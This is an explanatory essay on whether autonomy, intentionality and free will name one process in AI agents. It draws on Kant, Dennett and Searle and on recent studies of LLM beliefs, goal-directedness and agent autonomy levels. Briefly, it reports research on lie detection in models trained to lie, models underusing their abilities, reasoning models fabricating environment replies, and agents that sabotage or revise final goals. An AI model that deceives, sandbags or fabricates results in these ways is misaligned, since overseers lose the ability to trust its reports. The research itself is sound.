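# Whether autonomy, intentionality and free will name one process in artificial agents

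## What the words mean and what it is for them to name one process

An artificial agent is a computer system that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them in pursuit of a goal. The term covers game-playing programs, self-driving cars and factory robots, but in the 2020s it has mostly come to mean the language-model agent, which is a large language model connected to memory, tools and a loop that lets it work through a task in many steps. People describe these systems in words they first used for each other. They call an agent autonomous, credit it with intentions, and say that it chooses freely, acts independently and produces original work.

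Philosophers have mostly studied these capacities separately. Some writers on AI lean instead toward the one-process claim, which holds that autonomy, intentionality, free will, originality and independence all refer to one underlying process when applied to an artificial agent. If the claim is true, a developer who shows that an agent can work overnight without supervision has also shown something about whether it acts freely; otherwise, that inference is an easy mistake to make. Facal (2026), in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, reports on a symposium that the Canadian AI consortium IVADO held in May 2026. The report describes how people in public and sometimes scientific discussion mix the engineers' vocabulary with the philosophers', and so attribute choices and even intentions to systems that engineers call agents in a much weaker sense.

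### The words, tried on a thermostat and a bug-fixing agent

In an old mechanical thermostat, a strip made of two metals bends as the room cools. At the temperature the householder has set, the strip closes a circuit and the boiler fires. When a programmer asks a language-model agent to fix a software bug, the agent reads the bug report, searches the code, writes a change, runs the tests, reads the failures and tries again, perhaps for hours.

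Both are autonomous in the engineering sense, which is working without outside intervention. That usage owes much to Wooldridge and Jennings (1995), in *Intelligent agents*, a survey of a young field that had no agreed definition of its central term. They separated a weak notion of an agent from a strong one. On the weak notion an agent is a computer system, usually software, with four properties:

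- autonomy: it operates without the direct intervention of humans or others, and has some control over its actions and internal state;
- social ability: it exchanges messages with other agents or with people;
- reactivity: it perceives its environment and responds in good time;
- pro-activeness: it takes the initiative toward goals and does more than respond.

The strong notion adds concepts that people normally apply to human beings, such as knowledge, belief, intention and obligation, and some researchers include emotion. The bug-fixing agent has all four weak properties. The thermostat runs unattended and reacts to the temperature, but it exchanges no messages and seems to show little initiative, since it does nothing until the room cools. So autonomy entered the engineers' vocabulary as one of four properties, and intention was not among them. Wooldridge and Jennings also cite a 1990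 thesis by Shardlow, who searched cognitive science for a unifying concept behind agenthood. He concluded that if there is more to an agent than beliefs and desires, the extra thing "admits no unified account within cognitive science".

Thirty years later Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, compared seven definitions of an AI agent from computer science and found autonomy in every one. They define autonomy as the capacity to act without external direction or control, and they grade it separately from efficacy (roughly, how much the system can affect its environment), goal complexity and generality. They do not require human-like mental states, and note that a robot may find its way around a room and do complicated work there without having beliefs about the room that resemble a person's.

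Moral philosophers use "autonomy" differently, to mean governing oneself by reasons or rules one accepts. In Kant's version, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Moral Philosophy* summarises it, a rational will is free in the sense that it makes the law that binds it. The thermostat accepts no rules. The bug-fixing agent follows many rules, some from the programmer's request and some from its training, but people dispute whether it accepts any of them.

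Independence is a looser word, and it means little unless one says what something is independent of. The thermostat is independent of the householder between adjustments, but the temperature of the room determines everything it does. The bug-fixing agent is independent of the programmer from one minute to the next, but hardly of the company that trained it. O'Brien (2019), in *Intentional agency*, holds that an intentional agent must have some causal independence from desires implanted by a designer or by biology. She then imagines a computer that, in a certain state of information, has an 80% chance of suppressing such a desire and a 20% chance of acting on it. The designer no longer directly determines the outcome, but O'Brien doubts that the computer controls it either, because a more complicated causal chain inside a machine may still be only a series of things happening there.

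"Intentionality" has two senses that are easily confused. In the broad philosophical sense it is aboutness, the property of a state that represents something. A belief that the kettle is on, for example, is about the kettle. In the everyday sense it is acting on purpose. O'Brien lists the two as separate conditions on an intentional agent, and points out that someone who whistles while working seems to act purposefully with no purpose in mind. The same event can also be done on purpose under one description but not under another. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, a person turns on a light on purpose and thereby alerts a burglar without meaning to. The same pattern appears when the bug-fixing agent's change makes the failing test pass and also breaks the login page. Philosophers also disagree about what aboutness requires, including whether the metal strip represents the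 temperature just because its bend varies reliably with it.

Free will has more definitions than the other terms combined. Functional free will fits artificial systems most readily. It requires intentional agency, alternatives to choose from and control over the resulting action, but not indeterministic physics. A thermostat doesn't qualify because it has two states but no control over which it enters. The bug-fixing agent drafts several repairs, tests them and keeps one, which at least resembles functional free will. Originality means producing something new that is credited to the system and not merely passed on from its makers or its data. The thermostat produces nothing new. A repair that appears in no earlier code might count as original, but it is hard to establish whether the agent deserves the credit.

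### Who joins the words together

Some writers hold part of the claim. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, treat autonomy and intentionality as "somewhat" interchangeable and combine them into one criterion. The physicist David Deutsch, in *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), joins autonomy, disobedience, creativity and free will in his account of what a thinking machine would need. The one-process claim goes further by joining all five words.

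The most famous identification is much older. In the *Groundwork for the Metaphysic of Morals* (1785, reworded for modern readers by Jonathan Bennett in 2005), Kant argued that freedom and autonomy are the same thing. He took a will to be the kind of causality that rational living beings have, and first defined a free will as one that can bring things about without alien causes determining it. But an effect must follow from its cause according to some law, so a lawless free will would be absurd. In nature something else always sets a cause to work, which Kant calls heteronomy. A free will must therefore be a law to itself, which is autonomy. Kant adds that a will is a law to itself only if it acts on maxims, or personal rules of action, that could also hold as universal laws, and this is the principle of morality. He concludes, in the Cambridge translation of the passage headed *The concept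 of freedom is the key to the explanation*, that "a free will and a will under moral laws are one and the same".

The autonomy in this argument is moral autonomy. For Kant, a thermostat is clearly heteronomous, because cold air makes its strip bend, and it would still be heteronomous if it ran unattended for a year. Anyone who cites Kant to show that an unsupervised program is free confuses moral autonomy with running unsupervised.

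Kant also saw a limit to what identifying freedom with self-legislation could explain. He wrote that we suppose ourselves free in order to think of ourselves as under moral laws, and then think of ourselves as under those laws because we have supposed ourselves free. Since the two concepts are equivalent, neither can explain the other. Their equivalence can at most bring different-looking representations of one object under one concept, as when 51/68 and 69/92 are both reduced to 3/4. Kant tried to avoid this circularity by proposing that people regard themselves from two standpoints, as parts of nature and as members of a world that reason alone can grasp, but this proposal doesn't describe a mechanism.

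Burgess (2026), in *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents*, reaches a similar view from engineering, putting selection among alternatives at the core of intent, free will and intentionality. His framework, Promise Theory, models any system, from molecules to people, as a set of agents that can make promises only about their own behaviour. He defines intent as selecting, from several possible courses of action, one whose outcome satisfies certain constraints. Free will is an agent's ability to make its own selection from alternatives it has assembled itself, without interference from other agents. Intentionality is then the ability to select from alternative next steps and so align an inner process with a represented outcome.

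Burgess's example of a simple selector is a car's automatic gearbox, which picks from a menu of gear ratios. It seems to meet his definition of intent, as does the thermostat, whose menu is on and off. But the manufacturer wrote both menus, so neither device has free will as he defines it. The bug-fixing agent comes closer because it drafts its own candidate repairs, although a programmer who vetoes half of them is interfering in a way the definition rules out. The definitions of intent and free will therefore overlap but do not cover all the same machines. Burgess says that it is false to equate agency with free will, and he thinks the free will that people experience is probably an illusion.

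The shared core does not show that one mechanism lies behind intent and free will. "Selection" describes a result, in which one of several possible things happened and which one depended on some constraint. Different mechanisms can produce that result. In the thermostat, a strip of metal does so. In the language-model agent, a network computes probabilities for the next fragment of text and a sampling step draws one, thousands of times over, while test results steer the loop around it. Calling both processes "selection" does not make them the same mechanism, just as a legal definition of "vehicle" that covers bicycles and lorries does not give them the same means of propulsion. Investigators can still use Burgess's definitions to find whatever does the selecting in a particular system, then check whether the same part is at work when the system picks from a fixed menu and when it makes up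 its own. The answer could differ from one system to the next.

### Four things the claim could mean

"Name one process" is ambiguous, and the arguments of Kant and Burgess bear on only one of its readings. There are at least four:

1. The words mean the same, or one follows from another by definition.
2. The words apply to the same systems, so that whatever is autonomous is also free, original and so on.
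3. One mechanism inside the agent produces everything the words describe.
4. One style of explanation covers everything the words describe, whatever mechanisms are involved.

Two terms can differ in meaning and still name the same thing, as "water" and "H2O" do. People used the word "water" for millennia without knowing any chemistry, and it took experiments to establish that water is H2O. Wooldridge and Jennings give a similar example with names. Zeus and Jupiter are the same god, yet someone can believe that Cronos is the father of Zeus without believing that he is the father of Jupiter. So a difference in meaning between "autonomy", "intentionality" and "free will" is no argument against their naming a single mechanism.

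Jade is the reverse case, in which one word names two minerals. Jadeite is a silicate of sodium and aluminium, and nephrite is a silicate of calcium and magnesium, but they look alike and jewellers sell both as jade. The shared name is no evidence that they are a single substance, and an argument from the shared definition of "selection" fails for the same reason.

The claim that two terms apply to the same things is weaker still. Vertebrates with hearts also have kidneys, but pumping blood and filtering it are different processes. The same style of explanation can also cover quite different hardware. An engineer explains both a thermostat and the float valve in a toilet cistern by negative feedback, though one contains a metal strip and the other a floating ball.

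### What would count for and against each reading

Two words differ in meaning exactly when one can describe, without contradiction, a case in which one applies and the other does not. A bank clerk who hands over money at gunpoint does it on purpose but not freely, and describing him this way involves no contradiction, unlike calling someone a married bachelor. O'Brien remarks that philosophers who ask what makes an agent autonomous, free or responsible already assume that some intentional agents are none of these, and she mentions children, sophisticated animals and adults under duress. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes the same distinction in the work of Alfred Mele, who does not present a theory of intentional action as a theory of autonomous or free action. This seems close to decisive against the words having the same meaning in ordinary philosophical usage. One can stipulate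 new meanings on which they coincide, but then the claim is about the words as redefined.

The reading on which the words apply to the same systems is simpler to refute, because it takes only one case in which one capacity is present or changes while another is absent or stays fixed. The thermostat is such a case, since it is autonomous in the engineering sense but has no original intentionality. Graded accounts of agency imply many more. At the IVADO symposium, as Facal reports, the philosopher Jeff Sebo distinguished minimal agency (goal-directed behaviour with some adaptive autonomy), intentional agency, which adds beliefs, desires and intentions, and rational agency, which adds reflection on those states and the capacity to revise them. A system with only minimal agency has some of the capacities and lacks others. A defender might restrict the claim to language-model agents and say that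 in them the capacities always arrive together. A survey of many such agents could support that claim, but it would still leave open whether the capacities are one process or separate ones that always occur together, as hearts and kidneys do.

Most people who speak of an "underlying process" presumably mean the mechanism, and observation alone does not settle much about mechanisms. It would help to change the supposed mechanism and see whether everything it is supposed to produce changes with it. If a researcher says that the planning loop of the bug-fixing agent is the one process, she can cut the loop down to a single step, leave the rest alone, and measure separately how long the agent works unaided, how well its behaviour fits a goal, how many alternatives it considers and how new its repairs are. The claim gains support if all four fall together and recover together when she restores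 the loop, and loses support if goal pursuit collapses while the novelty of the repairs stays the same.

Capacities can be lost together without being the same process. Switching off an agent's power abolishes all of them, but "free will" does not refer to the power supply. The intervention therefore has to change the proposed mechanism while preserving the general conditions the system needs to work at all. A dissociation can also mislead, because capacities that share a mechanism may depend on different parts downstream of it. A car engine drives both the wheels and the alternator, but if the alternator belt snaps, charging stops while the car keeps moving. The stronger evidence against a shared mechanism is a double dissociation, in which one intervention changes the first capacity and spares the second, and another does the opposite.

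If the programmer changes one setting so that the agent must wait for her approval before each command, the agent's engineering autonomy drops sharply. Its network, its stored information about the code and its way of drafting repairs stay the same. Engineering autonomy therefore depends partly on arrangements outside the agent, so the term cannot simply name a process inside it. A defender of the one-process claim has to mean something narrower by "autonomy", such as the inner ability to keep working if nobody steps in.

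The weakness of the explanatory reading is that it is the easiest to satisfy. It gains support whenever a single vocabulary, say of beliefs and goals, explains and predicts everything the five words describe, and it loses support when some of the cases need concepts that the vocabulary lacks. Philosophers call using this vocabulary for prediction the intentional stance, and Wooldridge and Jennings observe that it can be applied to more or less anything. They quote Yoav Shoham's example of a light switch, which can coherently be treated as a very cooperative agent that transmits current whenever it believes we want current. Shoham objected that this description gains us nothing, because we already understand the switch well enough without it.

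## Intentionality as aboutness and as the pursuit of goals

Shoham objected that attributing beliefs to a light switch does not help us predict anything we could not already predict. For some other systems, attributing beliefs helps a great deal, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett built a theory of belief on that fact. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) argues that anything whose behaviour we can predict reliably and extensively in this way is a believer in the fullest sense. If he is right, the two senses of intentionality apply to the same systems, because a system has states about the world exactly when it is useful to predict its behaviour by treating it as pursuing goals.

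### The intentional stance as a method

Dennett compares three ways of predicting what something will do. On the physical stance, one applies the laws of physics to what the thing is made of and what is acting on it. On the design stance, one ignores the materials and assumes that the thing will behave as designed. Most people can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. If someone pumps the clock full of liquid helium, knowing its design no longer helps, and one has to go back to physics.

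The intentional stance is for cases where even the design is out of reach. It has four steps:

1. Decide to treat the system as a rational agent.
2. Work out which beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose. As a rule, these are the truths that matter to its interests and that its experience has made available.
3. Work out which desires it ought to have, on the same grounds.
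4. Predict that it will act to further those desires in the light of those beliefs.

Suppose the bug-fixing agent has just read a failing test and the function that the test calls. The predictor assumes that the agent believes the function returns the wrong date, since this is a relevant truth it has had the chance to learn, and that it wants the test to pass, since the programmer asked for that. A rational agent with this belief and desire would edit the function, so the predictor expects an edit there. The prediction takes only a few seconds, but it leaves out almost everything about the text the agent will produce. Predicting from the physical stance would require following billions of multiplications, and the design stance helps little because no engineer wrote the network's rules by hand.

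Dennett thinks a false belief needs a special explanation of how the agent came to hold it, and he expects that explanation to consist mostly of true beliefs. If the agent calls a library function that no longer exists, perhaps it read an old manual that it had good reason to trust. Dennett also starts by assuming perfect rationality and revises downward as the case requires. A predictor who can always add one more mistaken belief can explain any behaviour after the event, so only predictions made beforehand really test the method.

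Dennett applies the intentional stance to people, clams, chess computers and even the thermostat, although the design stance is enough for the thermostat. In his earlier, more guarded view, as Stich (2011) presents it in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, some computers are undeniably intentional systems whether or not they really have beliefs. By 1981 Dennett no longer separated being an intentional system from really having beliefs. List (2024), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, restores a similar distinction, treating the success of the stance as evidence that a system is an agent rather than as what makes it one.

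### Original and derived intentionality

John Searle, Dennett's best-known opponent, thought that predictive success could not settle whether a system has real aboutness. The words "buy milk" on a shopping list are about milk only because people write and read them that way, so their intentionality is derived. The shopper's wish for milk is about milk without anyone interpreting it, so its intentionality is original, or what Searle called "intrinsic". Searle thought computers have only derived intentionality, because a program handles symbols by their form and the symbols have meaning only for the people who write and use the program. The bug-fixing agent may note that the login page fails on empty passwords, and an observer may predict its next ten steps from that note. On Searle's view, the note's intentionality is still derived, like the shopping list's.

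Dennett replied that human intentionality is derived too. His example is a drinks machine that accepts American quarters. When a coin of the right size and weight drops in, the machine enters a state that we would naturally say means "a quarter has arrived". Someone then ships the machine to Panama, where a local coin fits equally well, and the new owner keeps it for that reason. Nothing inside the machine has changed, but the same state now means that the local coin has arrived, because people have given the machine a different job. An American quarter would now trigger it in error. Dennett argues that natural selection gave human brains their jobs in a similar way, by preserving the ancestors whose inner states were useful.

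This reply removes one reason for denying aboutness to machines. If a history of selection can give human states their meaning, then the fact that people built or trained a network for a purpose cannot by itself show that its states lack meaning. But the shopping list gets its meaning from a mind, and natural selection involves no such mind. A follower of Searle can say that meaning which arises without an interpreter is what he called original. Training falls between the two cases, because the optimisation procedure understands nothing but adjusts the network using text that people wrote and toward answers that people prefer.

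Dennett's drinks machine also bears on the claim that the three terms name one process. If he is right, the machine in the same inner state can be about one coin in Ohio and another in Panama. Aboutness then depends partly on history and use, so "intentionality" in this sense cannot simply name a process inside the system, and neither can "autonomy" in the engineering sense.

### Belief-like states in language models

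Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, think that a language model could have beliefs even if all it does is predict the next word. They think the popular objection that it could not confuses what a system is for with how it works. Natural selection favoured reproduction, yet people track the truth about many things because doing so helped their ancestors reproduce. A model may likewise predict text better if it keeps track of what is true. They conclude that whether any model does so is largely an empirical question.

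Levinstein and Herrmann's own experiment gave evidence against the methods then available. Other researchers had trained probes, small classifiers that take in a model's internal activations but not its text, to tell true statements from false ones. Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt one such method for Meta's LLaMA 30b. On a set of scientific facts held back from training, the probes were right 81 to 83% of the time. On negated versions of such statements ("The earth doesn't orbit the sun"), accuracy fell to between 37 and 41%, worse than guessing. Training on the original facts and on negated statements about companies raised it only to between 53 and 60%. The probes had apparently learned a feature that accompanies truth in simple sentences. The model might still have had beliefs that the probes missed.

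Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, went on to propose four conditions, each a matter of degree, for calling an internal state belief-like:

- accuracy: the state is mostly correct where the model ought to know the answer;
- coherence: it gives consistent verdicts on negations, combinations and rewordings;
- uniformity: one way of reading it works across subjects, from cities to arithmetic;
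- use: the model relies on it, so that altering the state alters the output in a fitting way.

They report some weak evidence against uniformity. The direction in a model's activations that separates true statements from false ones can differ between affirmative and negated statements about the same cities.

The behavioural evidence is more favourable. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave nine language models 500 cases in each of three domains: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in transcripts of a party game, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. They made 16 separate requests about each case. Some requests were for an estimate, such as how likely the patient was to have the disease. Others were for a decision, such as whether to order a test when missing a sick patient is four times as bad as a false alarm.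 Smolin and Wilder then fitted a statistical model in which one hidden number per case, read as a degree of belief, had to account for all 16 answers, and a higher number could only raise the chance of acting.

For the capable models, predictions based on the number inferred from some of a model's answers ranked the remaining cases correctly roughly 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models, and adding a second hidden number did not detectably improve them. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) reports a similar trend, with larger models' stated beliefs passing consistency checks more often.

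The belief may belong to a particular stretch of reasoning rather than to the network itself. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times and asked for a probability after each stretch of reasoning. Differences between these stretches accounted for about half of the variation in a model's answers. They concede that a sceptic could accept every result and still deny that the models believe anything, as Searle would.

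The evidence from inside the models is weaker. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested lie detectors on 13 models trained to say the opposite of what they believed. Every detector that used activations or output probabilities did much worse on these models than on models that were only prompted to lie. Cooney concludes that current detectors cannot support confident claims about a model's beliefs. Capable models answer as though they had beliefs, but researchers are still looking for an internal state that meets all four conditions.

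### Measuring the pursuit of a goal

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns Dennett's idea into a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness. It measures how much better one can predict an agent's choices by assuming that the agent pursues a given goal than by guessing uniformly among its options.

The calculation starts from a utility function, which gives each outcome a value according to the goal. Real agents make mistakes, so the predictor must allow for every level of competence. For each level, MacDermott and colleagues take the most random way of choosing that achieves it, so as to assume nothing about the agent beyond the goal. For a single choice the result is a noisy optimiser, which takes each option with a probability proportional to exp(β × utility). At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it almost never misses. One picks the β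 that predicts the agent best, and the score is then

average of [log(probability that the noisy optimiser gives to the actual choice) − log(1 / number of options)].

Suppose the bug-fixing agent repeatedly chooses between a repair that passes the tests, worth +1, and one that fails them, worth −1. It takes the passing repair 90% of the time. The best β is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.10, because the noisy optimiser then chooses the passing repair with probability 3 / (3 + 1/3) = 0.9. With logarithms to base 2, which give the answer in bits, the score is

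0.9 × log₂(0.9 / 0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1 / 0.5) ≈ 0.76 − 0.23 = 0.53.

A more confident predictor, who put 99% on the passing repair, would score only 0.32, because the rare failures would surprise it so badly. Other agents facing the same choice score as follows:

| Share of choices that serve the goal | Best β | Score in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | +∞ | 1 |
| 90% | 1.10 | 0.53 |
| 80% | 0.69 | 0.28 |
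| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | −1.10 | 0.53 |
| 0% | −∞ | 1 |

MacDermott and colleagues use a mouse and some cheese as their example of the 80% case, and get 0.19 because they use natural logarithms. The last two rows look odd because an agent that always avoids the goal scores as high as one that always reaches it. The scores match because the measure is about prediction, and knowing the goal helps to predict both agents' behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues mention that the score could be given a minus sign for agents that do worse than chance.

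The thermostat also scores the full bit. If the goal is to keep the room near the set temperature and the strip always switches the boiler the right way, modelling the thermostat as a noisy optimiser predicts its behaviour perfectly.

An agent's goal-directedness score depends a good deal on which outcomes one measures. Any agent that behaves in a fixed way is maximally goal-directed toward its own actions, so we would learn little by scoring a language model on the text it outputs. Easy goals also lower the score. When MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the target area in a simulated grid, the best possible behaviour scored lower because more ways of behaving would have hit the target.

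### Tests on language models

A clumsy agent can try as hard as a skilled one, and a score based on success alone does not separate effort from skill. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, correct for this by defining goal-directedness as

(actual performance − random performance) / (performance with full use of the model's abilities − random performance).

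A model that does everything it can scores 1, even if it does the task badly.

Everitt and colleagues tested a model on the parts of a task separately to find out what it could do. In one task the model had to build the tallest tower it could with two blocks chosen from three, four or five. It could measure the blocks as often as it liked, but each reading had a random error of about 10%. They also asked the model only to estimate the height of one block, and used its errors to simulate the tower it would have built if it had measured as carefully in the full task. Other tasks asked for two towers of nearly equal height, and in some of them one action in five went wrong and passages from Wikipedia interrupted the model.

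They ran eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, 30 times on each task. Most did not make full use of their abilities. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only a step in a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and built a poor tower anyway. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to a full score. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its score, but it still fell short of a full one.

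The score was only weakly related to capability. GPT-4 and GPT-4o built a specified set of towers almost perfectly when that was the whole task, but their scores fell because they did no better than the other models when they also had to plan the towers. The models kept roughly the same order across all four tasks, which suggests a fairly stable trait. The link to capability is weak partly because the score is defined by dividing by what the model can do. The models date from early 2025 or before, and Everitt and colleagues left out reasoning models because these often made up the environment's replies, so the ranking may be of little use for judging the agents of late 2026.

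A later study, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026), looked inside the model as well as at its behaviour. GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, had to move through text grids to a goal square. The share of its steps that were optimal fell from 97% on the smallest grids to 79% on the largest. Rotating or mirroring a grid made no significant difference, as one would expect of an agent guided by the goal. But when a grid contained a useless key, the agent picked it up in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its wrong steps led toward it, perhaps because keys usually mean progress in games.

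A wrong step might show that the agent lacks a purpose, or only that it is mistaken about where things are. To tell these apart, Arghal and colleagues trained probes to decode a map of the grid from the model's activations. The maps were coarse, with about 70% of squares right. On average, 58% of the steps that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map, so the agent may often have been moving sensibly toward a goal whose location it had wrong. However, some of these matches would occur by chance, since the agent had only four moves to choose from. When the researchers altered the activations in a single layer at the positions the probes had used, the agent's choices did not change. The choices changed only when they altered all layers at once, and then only at certain positions. The agent may not use the decoded map to choose its moves, so Herrmann and Levinstein's condition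 of use has not been met here.

### Why behaviour does not settle the goal

In these tests the researchers supplied the goal and asked how well the agent pursued it. Inferring an unknown goal from behaviour is harder. If every outcome has zero reward, any behaviour is optimal, because no alternative would have earned more. The zero reward function therefore fits a diligent agent, one that acts at random and one that sabotages the task equally well. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) use this classical result to argue that behaviour alone cannot show whether a system meaningfully has a goal. They add that a rock fits the goal of rolling downhill, and that a broken thermostat stuck on 20 degrees fits the goal of setting the room to 20 degrees.

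Maximum entropy goal-directedness gives the zero function a score of zero, because a noisy optimiser guesses uniformly when all outcomes are worth the same. But the investigator adds the rule that a goal must beat a uniform guess, and many rival goals also satisfy that rule, especially once beliefs can vary. For example, a bug-fixing agent would edit the wrong file if it wanted to fix the bug and believed that the fault lay there, but also if it knew where the fault lay and wanted the repair to fail.

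Experiments can narrow the choice. If the programmer tells the agent where the fault is and it still edits the wrong file, the innocent explanation becomes less likely. Any finite set of experiments will leave some underdetermination, but that is true of most scientific hypotheses and doesn't show that the agent has no goal. Whether "goal" can still name an inner process under the stance is a separate dispute.

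### Whether aboutness and goal-directedness are one thing

Someone taking the intentional stance ascribes beliefs and desires together because neither predicts behaviour on its own, but a system can still have one without the other.

If reliable variation with the temperature is enough for aboutness, a thermometer's reading is about the temperature, although the thermometer pursues no goal. Under a stricter definition of aboutness, such as Herrmann and Levinstein's four conditions, a thermostat has no beliefs but still scores a full bit for goal-directedness. A stricter definition of goal pursuit can exclude the thermostat too. In *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) require an agent to represent how its actions relate to outcomes and to adapt when that relation changes. On their definition, anything that pursues goals also has states about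 the world, but something can have such states without pursuing goals, as a program that models tomorrow's weather may.

Beliefs and goals also vary separately within a single language model. Smolin and Wilder varied the stakes so that missing a sick patient counted as 2 to 19 times as bad as a false alarm, and one inferred belief per patient predicted the capable models' decisions across that range. The model's assigned goal changed while its belief about the patient stayed the same. The reverse happens when the bug-fixing agent reads a corrected manual and changes its beliefs about the library but keeps the same task. Beliefs and goal pursuit may also develop at different rates. Belief-like coherence rose with capability in Smolin and Wilder's nine models, while goal-directedness had little relation to capability in the eight that Everitt and colleagues tested. However, the studies had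 no models in common and measured very different things.

This double dissociation shows that aboutness and goal-directedness are not one capacity, though the same parts of the network may fill both roles. Defenders of the one-process claim therefore have to say which of the two they mean by "intentionality" before asking whether "autonomy" or "free will" refers to it too.

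## Autonomy and independence from users, designers and surroundings

"Autonomy" in the engineering sense also needs clarifying, because an agent may be independent of the person using it, the company that built it or the events around it.

Suppose the programmer gives the bug-fixing agent full permissions and goes home for the night. Until morning, the agent hardly depends on her. It depends on the company that trained it as much as before, because the same trained network produces every step. It also depends heavily on its surroundings, since each test result changes what it does next. If a fault then cuts off the test results and the agent keeps editing, it becomes more independent of its surroundings and worse at its job, while its dependence on the programmer and the company stays the same.

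### Independence from users

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its developers design it to operate without its user's involvement. The user is whoever makes the initial request, which may be a person or another AI agent. They distinguish five levels by the role that remains for the user. For the bug-fixing agent, the levels would look roughly like this:

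| Level | User's role | What the programmer does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans the repair herself and calls on the agent for single jobs, such as completing a line of code |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, edits the agent's code freely and can take over at any point |
| 3 | Consultant | Answers the agent's questions and requests changes, but leaves most of the planning and editing to it |
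| 4 | Approver | Steps in only when the agent is stuck, needs a password or is about to do something risky |
| 5 | Observer | Reads the log and can do nothing else except shut the agent down |

Feng and colleagues treat an agent's level of autonomy as a design decision, since a developer can move an agent from level 1 to level 5 just by changing when it has to stop for the user. They distinguish autonomy from agency, which they understand broadly as the capacity to form an intention and act on it. In one of their examples, an agent whose only tool is a calculator has little agency, but it has high autonomy if it runs calculations in the background all day without supervision. An agent with many tools that keeps asking its user for feedback has more agency and less autonomy.

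This is a modest dissociation, because Feng and colleagues use "intention" to mean only an impetus for action, and the two agents differ mainly in their tools. The example shows that an agent with less supervision can also have a narrower range of action. It does not settle whether an unsupervised system could lack intentions in a stricter sense, although the thermostat suggests it could.

Feng and colleagues propose an "assisted evaluation" to find an agent's level of autonomy. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone, and it counts as level 5 if its success rate reaches a chosen threshold. Otherwise the tester helps a little more in each round, starting with approvals and moving on to consultation, until the agent reaches the threshold. The result depends partly on capability, which Feng and colleagues wanted to keep separate from autonomy. A clumsy agent designed with no channel for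 user input is at level 5 by their definition, but it would fail the tasks alone and be rated lower.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measures how long each turn lasts in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeded rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, and then fell somewhat. The rise showed no jumps when new models came out. Anthropic infers that better models were only part of the cause, and that the models could handle more independence than users were giving them.

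Turn length is a rough measure, as Anthropic acknowledges, because a faster model does the same work in a shorter turn. It is also a poor measure of supervision. Newer users let Claude Code run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. But experienced users were also more likely to step in when something went wrong, interrupting about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Whether the agent is more independent with experienced users therefore depends on whether one counts the permissions it needs or the interventions it gets. Claude Code also affects the number of interventions, because it stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

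OpenAI found that in May 2026 more than 70% of the users of its coding agent Codex gave it a task that would take a person over an hour. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, reports on agents used by the company's own researchers over the preceding six months. People intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without intervention in October 2026, up from 23% in March. The rate varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the software that serves models to users.

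The hours in OpenAI's figures are the time a person would need, and the agent may finish much sooner. The longest actual running time here comes from Digiday's *At S4 Capital's Monks, agents can run autonomously, unsupervised for days*, in which Wesley ter Haar, an executive at the advertising business Monks, says its coding agents worked unsupervised for 36 to 48 hours. That is one company's account of its own agents, and most of the work was on its own software, where a mistake would do clients little harm.

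### Independence from designers

Nobody at Monks watched the agents for two days, but the staff had written the requirements beforehand. An agent can depart from the goals it receives to different degrees:

- It can carry out a given goal. The bug-fixing agent follows the programmer's steps for making the login test pass.
- It can choose subgoals. The agent decides to reproduce the fault first and then replace an outdated library, though nobody mentioned either step.
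- It can revise its final goals. The agent stops treating a working login page as worth having and pursues something else for its own sake.

Current agents routinely carry out the goals they are given and choose subgoals. On projects lasting several days, the agents at Monks divide the work among themselves, test their code against the requirements and review each other's code. Ter Haar said that until a few months earlier developers had to write detailed instructions for this division of labour, but that current models set it up themselves. Agents therefore now choose subgoals that people used to choose, while staff still set the requirements.

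OpenAI describes a similar division of labour in its research. People set the priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. The company sorted the text its agents produced by the kind of research work it served. High-level planning was still a minimal share of the text in August 2026, although every kind of work had grown since January. That share may understate the agents' part in planning, because a decision about what to study fits into one sentence, while the code to study it may run to thousands of lines.

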